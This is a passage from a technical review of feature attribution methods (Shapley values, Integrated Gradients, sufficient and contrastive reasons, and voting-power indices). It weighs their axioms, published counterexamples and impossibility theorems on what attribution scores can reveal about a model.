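The Shapley value uses only the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the square makes no difference. Integrated Gradients depends on how the model behaves between them. We can explain its score of 2/3 for x₂ by writing the model as x₁ × x₂ × x₂ and treating the three factors as separate features. Each factor gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and two of the factors are x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a general version of this link for smooth models. If we split each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and treat each step as a feature, the Shapley values of a feature's steps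 add up to its Integrated Gradients score in the limit, as the steps shrink.

The better answer depends on the question. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which supports equal scores. But a 1% increase in x₂ raises the output by about 2%, compared with 1% for x₁, which supports a higher score for x₂.

### Would people accept these axioms?

Most people asking about the model would probably accept that a feature it doesn't use should score zero. But someone auditing a lender may want race to get a score even if the model never receives it directly, because the lender could discriminate through a stand-in such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Kumar and colleagues mention this practice, known as redlining. Conditional sampling can give race a score in such cases, which some researchers count as an advantage and others call a paradox.

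Symmetry is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the two features. The experiments on causal selection suggest that people often consider other things, such as which factor is unusual. Some researchers also want to drop symmetry when one feature causes another. In 2019, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

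Completeness makes most sense when there is a fixed amount to divide, which is the kind of task Shapley designed his value for. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer may want every dollar explained. But importance need not be a share of a fixed amount. In the earlier loan example under AND, fixing either problem reverses the refusal, so a person could reasonably call each problem decisive. Removal scores of 1 and 1 reflect this, but they break completeness because they sum to 2 rather than 1.

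Linearity is the rule least recognizable as part of the ordinary idea of importance. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient", since the sum of two unrelated games has no obvious meaning. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it by arguing that scores impose a linear summary on the model, so they should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Many real models have such structure. For example, a random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and it would be odd if the forest's explanation were not the average of the trees' explanations.

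Young's theorem also weakens the objection, because it derives the Shapley value without assuming linearity. Young uses an assumption that is easier to accept, which is that if a feature adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's in every context, its score for the first model should not be lower. Completeness and linearity still cause problems when people use scores to predict the effect of a change, as a later section shows.

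### The case against averaging

Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value fits common intuitions about additive models with independent features. They object mainly to how it treats models with interactions. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero. Unless all the features are known, the expected output is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For instance, with two features, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. Yet raising x₂ by 1 would increase the output to 11, while raising x₁ by 1 would increase it only to 1.1.

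Kumar and colleagues argue that, for someone who wants to know which change would have the largest effect, this is as uninformative as giving equal shares to every relevant feature of a linear model. A defender can reply that the scores compare the prediction with the average case, and that both factors were equally necessary in that comparison. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also gives equal shares here. The example is therefore a stronger objection to using the scores to choose a change than to using them to divide credit.

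Their second objection is that the Shapley value combines answers to many different questions, some of which people find far more relevant than others. Each marginal contribution corresponds to a question of the form "why this output with feature i and the features in S, rather than the output with S alone?" Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, even when they know which mutation was responsible, because neither mutation was necessary on its own.

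If both mutations are present and the baseline has none of the three factors, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The ranking therefore agrees with people's preference. What the scores don't express is why temperature ranks first, which is that the long wings could not have grown without it. (A later section covers Shapley residuals, which measure how much of v a list of separate scores leaves out.)

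Kumar and colleagues also show that a score can't be read as advice on how to change a feature. Let f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the population. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and x gets a score of 2. The score is positive and the person's x is above average, but any further increase would lower the output.

### One rule, many value functions

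The uniqueness theorem takes the value function v as given, but several value functions can represent the same model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer any particular method. Even independent sampling has two versions, which can give different scores. Suppose the model is the AND of two features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Drawing whole inputs from the data gives an average output of 1/2, so the scores for the input (1, 1) sum to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Drawing each feature separately gives an average output of 1/4, so the scores sum to 3/4.

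An axiom may also hold for v but not for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that outputs y² and ignores x. For a rare input where x and y are both 5, conditional sampling gives each feature a score of about 11.25. The zero axiom still holds for v, because knowing x changes the expected output, but a reader would expect x to score zero because the model ignores it.

They claim that linearity fails in the same way, but their example is weaker. They add the models y² and x, and score each model using only the feature it depends on. If both features are included every time, y scores 11.25 for the model y², 2 for the model x, and 13.25 for their sum, as linearity requires.

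Scores also depend on which columns count as features. Catav and colleagues' example showed that adding copies of a feature can change every score. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different conclusions if one column is a sensitive characteristic and another is a harmless-looking substitute that always matches it. The result could depend on whether the auditors count the substitute as a feature.

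Sundararajan and Najmi's solution is to use a single baseline and state the axioms directly for the model. Their uniqueness result for this version, called Baseline Shapley, adds affine scale invariance and a monotonicity condition to Shapley's axioms. Under the monotonicity condition, if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the input must not lower its score. The user still has to choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as useful. For example, a baseline with the same age as a refused applicant gives age a score of zero and leaves the attribution to things the applicant can change. Using a single baseline answers the complaint that the method is ambiguous, although two people who choose different baselines will still get different scores.

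Sarpong and Commey extend the point to other methods. Their survey draws on 105 works and sorts additive methods by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs around the original, and the quantity a method conserves as it passes scores through a network. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind published scores.

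### Building scores from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for smooth models, any method that obeys completeness, linearity and the zero axiom scores each feature as the gradient at a chosen point times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity assumption, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. They infer that such methods may share the known faults of multiplying gradients by inputs, such as highlighting only the edges in an image.

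The remainder can be large for a curved model. For x₁x₂², the gradient at the input gives scores of 1 and 2, far from the 1/3 and 2/3 given by Integrated Gradients or the 1/2 and 1/2 given by Shapley values. Integrated Gradients also breaks the continuity assumption that small changes in a model's outputs cause only small changes in its scores. Adding sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n to a model changes no output by more than 1/n. But with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it changes the two scores by 1 and −1, however large n is.

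Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative starts with a model so simple that its scores seem obvious. The model takes two features between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 inside some rectangle and 0 outside it. If x₁ lies within the rectangle's range for feature 1, that feature's score is the length of the rectangle's range for feature 2. Otherwise, its score is zero. The reasoning is that when the range for feature 2 is long, most values of feature 2 fall within it, so feature 1 deserves more of the credit.

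Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by a number. Adding up their scores, and letting the rectangles shrink, gives:

score(1) = average of f(x₁, y) over all y from 0 to 1

For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), feature 1 scores 1/3 and feature 2 scores 1/2. These sum to 5/6, so the method does not satisfy completeness. This version also violates the zero axiom, because if the model outputs x₂, feature 1 scores 1/2 even though the model does not use it. Different scores for the rectangles lead to different methods, so the user still has to choose one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only one classical axiom, linearity. They call it reasonable, but Kumar and colleagues found it the least convincing.

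### An early test of methods in practice

A proof about a formula may not hold for a program that approximates it. In 2022, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues tested this on neural networks that classify images in *Do Explanations Explain?* They started with an image of random noise and used the network to generate two patches. The first raised the network's output for a class A. The second raised the output for a different class B, and they optimized it so that adding or removing it left the output for A unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present. An explanation of the output for A should therefore give this null patch no credit.

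They generated 1,000 such images and measured the null patch's score relative to the total. The average was 0.534 for Integrated Gradients and 1.03 for DeepSHAP. It was only 0.135 for GradCAM, which uses activity in a network's late layers, and 0.047 for Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. So the two methods with the strongest claims to obey axioms did much worse than two without such claims.

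These figures do not refute the theorems, because the optimization made the patch only approximately irrelevant, and only when it was added or removed as a whole. Individual pixels could still affect the output for A, as could the half-faded patches that Integrated Gradients passes through. The zero axiom does not apply to pixels that have such effects. The DeepSHAP result could reflect either this limitation or the layer-by-layer approximation described above.

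Khakzar and colleagues ran another test with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output, as in the OR model. They measured whether the two patches' scores rose and fell together across images. For Extremal Perturbation, the correlation was −0.680, because it tended to select only one of the patches. It was therefore the worst method at sharing credit between interchangeable patches, although it was the best at ignoring an irrelevant one.

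## Can importance be defined by what is enough for a prediction and what would change it?

Attribution scores divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Importance can also be defined by which features were enough to produce the prediction, and which would have to change to produce a different one. This can distinguish models that have the same scores. In the first section's loan example, the AND and OR models gave the same Shapley values, although two problems were needed for a refusal under AND and only one under OR.

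### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the two main definitions. Let f be the model, x the input to explain and S a set of features.

- S is a sufficient reason if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S.
- S is a contrastive reason if f(y) ≠ f(x) for at least one input y that agrees with x on all the features outside S.

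Here, "every input" means every combination of allowed values, including combinations that never occur in the data. If the output is a number, one can treat two outputs as equal when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

Adding a feature to a reason of either kind gives another reason of that kind, so the interesting reasons are the minimal ones, which stop being reasons if any feature is removed. Much of the literature calls minimal sufficient reasons abductive explanations and minimal reasons of the other kind contrastive explanations.

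Suppose a lender's model has four yes-or-no features: a steady income (1), a home (2), savings (3) and a guarantor (4). It approves a loan according to this rule:

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR (x₃ AND x₄))

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*; the loan story is added here. For an applicant who has all four things, the minimal sufficient reasons for approval are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. The minimal contrastive reasons are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Losing the income is enough for a refusal, but losing the home is not, because the savings and the guarantor together can replace it. The applicant would also have to lose one of those.

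The two kinds of reason determine each other. A set of features is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it can never change the prediction, so those outside features are not a contrastive reason. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. The minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive reason, and vice versa. A program that has found all the minimal reasons of one kind can use them to work out the minimal reasons of the other kind without running the model again.

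A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason or, equivalently, to at least one minimal contrastive reason. All four features are relevant for this applicant. For someone with an income, a home and a guarantor but no savings, the only minimal sufficient reason is {1, 2}, income and home. Savings and guarantor are then irrelevant to the approval, although the model uses both, because relevance in this sense is defined for one prediction at a time.

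### Relevance, dependence and responsibility

An older definition of relevance is global and concerns the data. In 1997 Ron Kohavi and George John called a feature strongly relevant to a target Y if knowing it changes the probabilities of Y even when all the other features are known. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but knowing it changes the probabilities of Y when only some subset of the other features is known. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches and the target depends on height, both columns are only weakly relevant.

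The two notions of relevance are connected when Y is the model's own output and every combination of values can occur. A feature is then strongly relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal reason for at least one input. Savings are strongly relevant to the lender's model, even though they are irrelevant to the approval of the applicant who has no savings.

Afchar, Guigue and Hennequin (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, start from functional dependence. An output depends functionally on a set of features if any two inputs with the same values for those features have the same output. A sufficient reason applies this idea to a single input. Afchar and colleagues use a relaxed form of this definition for both whole datasets and single inputs. They computed the correct attributions for synthetic datasets and compared them with the results of many leading methods, some of which gave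 wrong attributions even after optimization.

Responsibility, unlike relevance, comes in degrees. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters for the winner has a responsibility of 1.

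For a model with yes-or-no features, this degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal contrastive reason that contains the feature. In the lender's model, for the applicant with all four things, income has degree 1 and each of the others has degree 1/2. For the refused loan, each problem has degree 1 in the AND version and 1/2 in the OR version. These degrees don't add up to a fixed total, but the applicant can see from them how many problems she has to fix.

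### A relevant feature with a score of zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued that Shapley values can contradict relevance. A feature irrelevant to a prediction can get a non-zero score, and a relevant feature can get zero. Both can happen in the same explanation, so a reader would look at the wrong feature. Their criticism applies even when the Shapley values are computed exactly.

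One of the smallest examples comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. The model has two features and three possible outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The input is (1, 1), so the output is 3. The output stays at 3 as long as x₁ is 1, and changing x₁ always changes the output. The set {1} is therefore the only minimal sufficient reason and the only minimal contrastive reason, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

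For the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output under independent sampling, with all four combinations equally likely:

v(∅) = 2.5, v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 3.5, v({1, 2}) = 3

Feature 1 contributes 0.5 if it is added first and −0.5 if it is added second, so its average score is 0. Feature 2 contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its average score is 0.5. Feature 2 therefore gets all the credit, even though it makes no difference to this prediction.

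The zero axiom doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees a score of zero only to features that never change v. Feature 2 does change v: when x₁ is 0, the output is 4 if x₂ is 1 and 0 if x₂ is 0, so learning that x₂ is 1 raises the average output. Feature 2's whole score comes from inputs in which feature 1 differs from its actual value.

The example also depends on treating the outputs as quantities. If they are codes for three categories, an average such as 2.5 is meaningless. Swapping the codes 0 and 4 changes the scores from 0 and 0.5 to 1 and −0.5, although the model still sorts inputs into the same categories. If the outputs are amounts of money, the average is meaningful, and a defender of the scores can say that they explain why the output is 0.5 above average, not what keeps it at 3.

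A second example avoids the problem of codes because its outputs are only 0 and 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree equivalent to the following rule, retold here as an alarm. The alarm sounds (output 1) when exactly one of three sensors is triggered, unless someone has muted it. In the case to be explained, no sensor is triggered and the alarm is not muted, so it is silent. The only minimal sufficient reason for the silence is that all three sensors are off, so the mute switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in absolute terms than each sensor's value of −0.120.

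The signs of the scores offer a partial defence, since the switch's score is positive and being unmuted does make the alarm more likely to sound. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the switch plays no part either in keeping the alarm silent or in making it sound. But while the alarm is unmuted, triggering any one sensor would set it off, and if it were muted, the sensors couldn't make it sound at all. The switch therefore matters to how secure the silence is, even though it isn't needed to explain why the alarm is silent now.

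Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They answer that irrelevant features should count as unimportant, and support this with a result about adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of alterations that produces such an example. This adds little independent support because they don't limit the size of the alterations, so a minimal set of them is the same as a minimal contrastive reason.

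### How common are the contradictions?

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in absolute score at least once. In 4.0%, a relevant feature had a score of zero and an irrelevant one had a non-zero score at the same input.

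These percentages count a function if the problem occurs at any of its 16 inputs. The rates per prediction, also based on the paper's totals, are much lower. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of all predictions, and the most extreme contradiction, in which the relevant feature gets a zero, occurs in about 0.5%. The census gives every function equal weight, and most of these functions follow no simple pattern, so the rates may not hold for trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong ranking can occur with any number of features, but leaves open how the functions with such problems are distributed.

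### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the contradictions on the value function, not on Shapley's rule. Two of the three had produced the counterexamples themselves. The three propose replacing the average output with a function that refers to the prediction being explained. One version measures how often the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their values. Another gives 1 to every sufficient reason and 0 to every other set.

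The Shapley values for the two examples show what each change achieves:

| Value function | Three-output model: x₁ | Three-output model: x₂ | Alarm: switch | Alarm: each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.172 | −0.120 |
| Share of inputs that keep the prediction | 0.5 | 0 | −0.172 | 0.120 |
| 1 for a sufficient reason, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The change in the second row corrects the three-output model and removes the dependence on codes, but it cannot correct the alarm. With only two outputs, 0 and 1, the share of inputs that keep the prediction is either the average output or 1 minus the average output, so the scores stay the same or change sign. Every contradiction that Marques-Silva and Huang counted among the functions with yes-or-no outputs therefore remains.

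The third row matches relevance in both examples, and it always will. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it scores zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, and nothing can cancel that contribution because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that this value function requires only a test of whether a given set is sufficient, so it applies to models with any kind of output.

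The drawback is that v no longer measures degrees. If fixing some features preserves the prediction for 999 of every 1,000 ways of filling in the rest, v gives those features no more value than the empty set. The scores also don't measure how far the output is from average. The choice depends on whether the reader wants to know what guarantees this prediction or what moved it away from the typical one.

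### Turning reasons back into scores

A single minimal reason can be a poor explanation. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and needs it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three minimal sufficient reasons for approval: her age and purpose together, her credit score, and her bank balance. If the lender gives only the first, she cannot tell that her credit score alone would have been enough. The lender could list all three reasons, but for a larger model the list may be too long to read.

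Biradar and colleagues therefore combine the reasons into one score per feature, using two measures of voting power from political science. The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal sufficient reasons that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index also weights each reason by 1 divided by the number of features in it, so shorter reasons count more. In the loan example, age, purpose, credit score and bank balance all get 1 on the first index. On the second, age and purpose get 1/2, and the other two get 1. In 2023, Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey independently proposed scores equivalent to both indices, under the name formal feature attribution.

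Their third measure, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient reason that contains the feature. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility uses contrastive reasons instead. In this example, the loan is refused only if the credit score, the bank balance and either age or purpose all change, so this degree is 1/3 for every feature.

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues compare these indices with others, including two based on all the sufficient reasons, minimal or not. Both measure how often adding a feature makes a set sufficient. The Shapley–Shubik index averages over arrival orders, so it is the Shapley value in the last row of the previous table. The Banzhaf index gives every set equal weight. The next table applies the scores to the first lender's model, for the applicant who has everything, with the first two indices divided by the number of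 minimal reasons.

| Score | Income | Home | Savings | Guarantor | Non-zero exactly for relevant features | Always sums to 1 | Same result from contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the average output | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | No | No | Does not apply |
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Yes | Yes | No |
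| Responsibility index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column matters because sufficient and contrastive reasons contain the same information. Counting minimal sufficient reasons ranks income first, since it appears in both. Counting minimal contrastive reasons ranks the home first, since it appears in two of the three, although losing the income is the only single change that leads to a refusal. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices avoid this conflict because they count the same events for either kind of reason. Whenever adding a feature turns a set into a sufficient reason, adding that feature to the features still outside the set turns those into a contrastive reason.

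Counting the reasons that contain a feature can also mislead when all the reasons are of one kind. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues describe a prediction with the minimal sufficient reasons {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction, but features 2 to 5 have higher Holler–Packel scores because they appear in two reasons. The responsibility index has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the size of the smallest reason containing each feature, so a feature in one reason of size two outranks a feature in ten reasons of size three.

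Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three measures is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms. All three lists require that features that appear in no minimal reason score zero, and that scores do not depend on the order in which the features are listed. For the two voting indices, a further axiom requires that a feature get the same score under two models if it has the same minimal reasons under both, and that gaining reasons never lower its score.

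These axioms are incompatible with scores that always sum to 1. Suppose that one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₁ OR x₂, and both features are 1. In the first model, feature 1 must score 1 because feature 2 scores zero. In the second, the features are interchangeable, so each must score 1/2. But feature 1 has the same minimal reason, {1}, in both models, so the axioms require its score to be the same. The Deegan–Packel scores in the table sum to 1 only because they are divided by the number of reasons, which means a feature's score can differ between models even when its minimal reasons are the same.

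Biradar and colleagues also tested their measures on models designed to hide discrimination. Each model used race or gender to make its prediction when the input looked realistic, and harmless features when the input did not. SHAP and LIME rely heavily on unrealistic inputs, so the harmless features can dominate their scores. The model designed to fool SHAP used race to predict the risk scores of defendants in Florida. SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of the people, the two voting indices for 86.7%, and the responsibility index for 94.6%. The last figure is less impressive because of ties, as the responsibility index also ranked each of the two harmless features first for about 61% of people. The voting indices did so for only about 15%, so they were more convincing at detecting discrimination in this test.

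### The cost of a guarantee

A prediction can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least 11 of its 21 yes-or-no features are 1, and all 21 are 1 in a given input. Any 11 features then form a minimal sufficient reason, so the prediction has 352,716 such reasons. Scores can summarize them, but in general a program has to find the reasons before it can combine them.

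Minimal reasons can also be very large. If a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its features are 1, changing any single feature changes the prediction, so the only sufficient reason is the entire input. For an image classifier, a sufficient reason for the label "dog" must include enough pixels to guarantee that label, whatever the other pixels are. The pixels that show the dog may not be enough if there is room beside it for a larger cat, or for a carefully chosen pattern that no camera would record.

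A program can easily find one minimal sufficient reason if it can quickly test whether a set of features is sufficient. It starts with all the features and tries dropping each one in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set is still sufficient. For the applicant with an income, a home, savings and a guarantor, trying to drop the home first leads to the set of income, savings and guarantor, while trying the savings first leads to income and home. Both sets are minimal, but the first is larger, so this method does not always find the smallest reason.

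Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for decision trees, even though people often regard these models as easy to interpret and testing whether a given set is sufficient is quick for them. NP-hard means that no known method is fast for every tree. For neural networks, even testing a given set is hard, because it requires proving that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction. Finding the smallest set is harder still, because it combines a search with that proof.

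Biradar and colleagues note that researchers use general-purpose solvers for neural networks and tree ensembles, while fast algorithms exist for simpler models, such as naive Bayes classifiers and models whose output never falls as a feature rises. Other researchers relax the guarantee by requiring the prediction to hold for only, for example, 95% of the ways to fill in the remaining features. These probabilistic reasons can contain far fewer features, but adding a feature to one can push that share below the required level, as a later section explains.

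## Does a score tell you what happens if the feature changes?

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that changing the feature would do nothing. Some applicants in the credit interviews reasoned this way, and researchers sometimes write as if this were true. The medical paper *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* states that a positive Shapley value means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". That wording is ambiguous, because a feature's current value may have pushed the output above the baseline even though raising the value further would lower the output.

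The previous sections described a few models in which this happens. Those examples don't show whether such models are rare, or whether a more careful reader could infer the direction of change from the scores in some other way.

### Reading scores as a statistical test

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading feature scores as a statistical test in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). The reader sees the scores for an input x, but not the model, and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x. For example, one hypothesis might be that a small increase in feature i raises the output, and the other that it does not.

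She may use any rule to turn the scores into an answer. The rule could look at the sign of one score, compare all the scores, or involve tossing a coin. Two numbers describe how good it is:

- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule gives the answer "raises", among all the models for which that answer is right.
- Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule gives the answer "does not raise", among all the models for which that answer is right.

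A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2. Sensitivity and specificity always sum to 1 for guessing, so a rule is useful only if they sum to more than 1.

The same set-up covers the belief that a score of zero means "no effect". The two hypotheses are then that the output changes when feature i changes a little, and that it stays the same. An engineer has to choose between them when she checks whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

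Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a method is complete and linear, then for every rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, then, no way of reading the scores is better than guessing. The theorem applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It requires only a weak form of linearity, in which, if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score must equal the score it would get from its own function.

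The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline distribution includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the question is about. If the question is about incomes within £1,000 of the applicant's, some baseline incomes must be further away than that. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near x with freely chosen values further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

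### How opposite models get the same score

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to be f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues use the input x = 0.1 and two models. Near this input, one model outputs x and the other outputs 0.2 − x, so both output 0.1 at the input itself. We can choose their values further away so that both averages are 0.1, which makes both scores zero.

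To fill in the numbers, suppose that the baseline is uniform between 0 and 1, and that each model is constant above 0.2:

| Output from 0 to 0.2 | Output above 0.2 | Average output | Score at x = 0.1 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Output rises |
| 0.2 − x | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Output falls |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| x | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Output rises |
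| 0.2 − x | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Output falls |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | None |

Scores of zero and 0.08 are each compatible with all three effects, and we could produce any other score by choosing a different value above 0.2. Knowing the prediction, the feature's value or the baseline doesn't help, because these are the same in every row. Most of the models in the table jump at 0.2, but replacing the jump with a steep slope would make almost no difference. The fifth model has no jump. It outputs the larger of 0.2 − x and zero, which a neural network can compute with a single unit.

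The theorem follows because the reader sees the same score for a rising model and a falling one, so her rule answers "raises" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. With several features, we can use a model that adds up one function per feature. Linearity lets us adjust each function separately until two models that behave differently near x have the same scores for every feature, so looking at the other features' scores doesn't help either.

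The scores do correctly describe a different change. With one feature and a single baseline b, the score is f(x) − f(b), which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves from b to x. But b may be far from x, and the reader usually wants to know the effect of a smaller change or one in the opposite direction.

### How often is the sign wrong?

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For a simple class of polynomials, the score has the wrong sign with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Someone who trusts the sign is then right between half and three quarters of the time, compared with half for a coin toss.

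They also trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then checked what readers could infer from the scores for 20 test examples. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the input sometimes did better. This is consistent with the theorem because methods such as the plain gradient are not complete.

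These experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in models that weren't specially constructed, but they involved small networks and few examples. The theorem assumes that the reader knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. In practice, the reader may know more. For instance, a lender may have built its model so that the predicted risk never rises with income. A reader who knows this doesn't need a score to find the direction of change for income.

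### Comparing two scores

The theorem concerns the scores for one input. Researchers who compare many people's scores, as in the business papers, have more information. In a one-feature model, the average output is the same for everyone, so subtracting one person's score from another's cancels it and leaves the difference between their outputs. Any two scores from the same row of the table would therefore give the right direction of change in the output between those two points.

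With more features, the same is roughly true of Baseline Shapley, the version with a single fixed baseline. If two inputs differ only in feature i, the difference between that feature's two scores is the average effect of the change over many contexts, in which some of the other features have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. This is why Baseline Shapley satisfies the monotonicity condition in its uniqueness result.

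*Shapley in Context* (2026) proves that Baseline Shapley also preserves diminishing and increasing effects. If each further step in a feature adds less to the output than the one before, it also adds less to the score. In the paper's example from financial language, replacing a blank with "stable" makes a text much more positive, so "stable" gets a large score. Replacing "stable" with "strong" adds only 0.37, because "stable" was already strongly positive.

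This guarantee has limited use for someone who can run the model. To compare two scores, she needs two inputs that differ only in one feature, and she could compare the model's outputs for those inputs instead. That would also show her the effect of the change with the other features at their actual values, rather than an average over contexts that may not resemble her case.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) presents a method that explains one house's predicted price relative to another's. The paper measures how often the scores follow the direction people would expect, with floor area and building grade raising the price and traffic noise lowering it. The versions that compare pairs of houses matched these expectations most often for all three features. This test compares the scores with people's expectations, not with the model's behaviour, so an accurate method would do badly if the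 model had wrongly learned that noise raises prices.

### Which changes does a method describe?

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps to explain why methods that use only inputs close to the original can do better. It shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the model, but differ in which inputs they use for the fit and how they measure its error. Only some of the fits are based on small changes to the input. The plain gradient uses only a vanishingly small neighbourhood of the input, and SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and averages the gradients. Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero, while occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP (the standard program for estimating SHAP values) switch features off completely.

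Han and colleagues also prove that no method is best for every kind of change. If a linear explanation of a nonlinear model is accurate for one set of changes to the input, there is always another set for which its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the linear functions. Readers therefore have to decide which changes they care about before asking which method is most accurate.

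The methods give different kinds of scores even for a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies a feature by −2 and the feature's value is −3. The gradient and SmoothGrad return −2, the effect of raising the feature by 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP return −2 × −3 = 6, which is positive although raising the feature lowers the output. Han and colleagues regard recovering a linear model's coefficients as a basic check that a method should pass. Integrated Gradients would pass this check without the multiplication by the input, but its scores would then no longer be complete.

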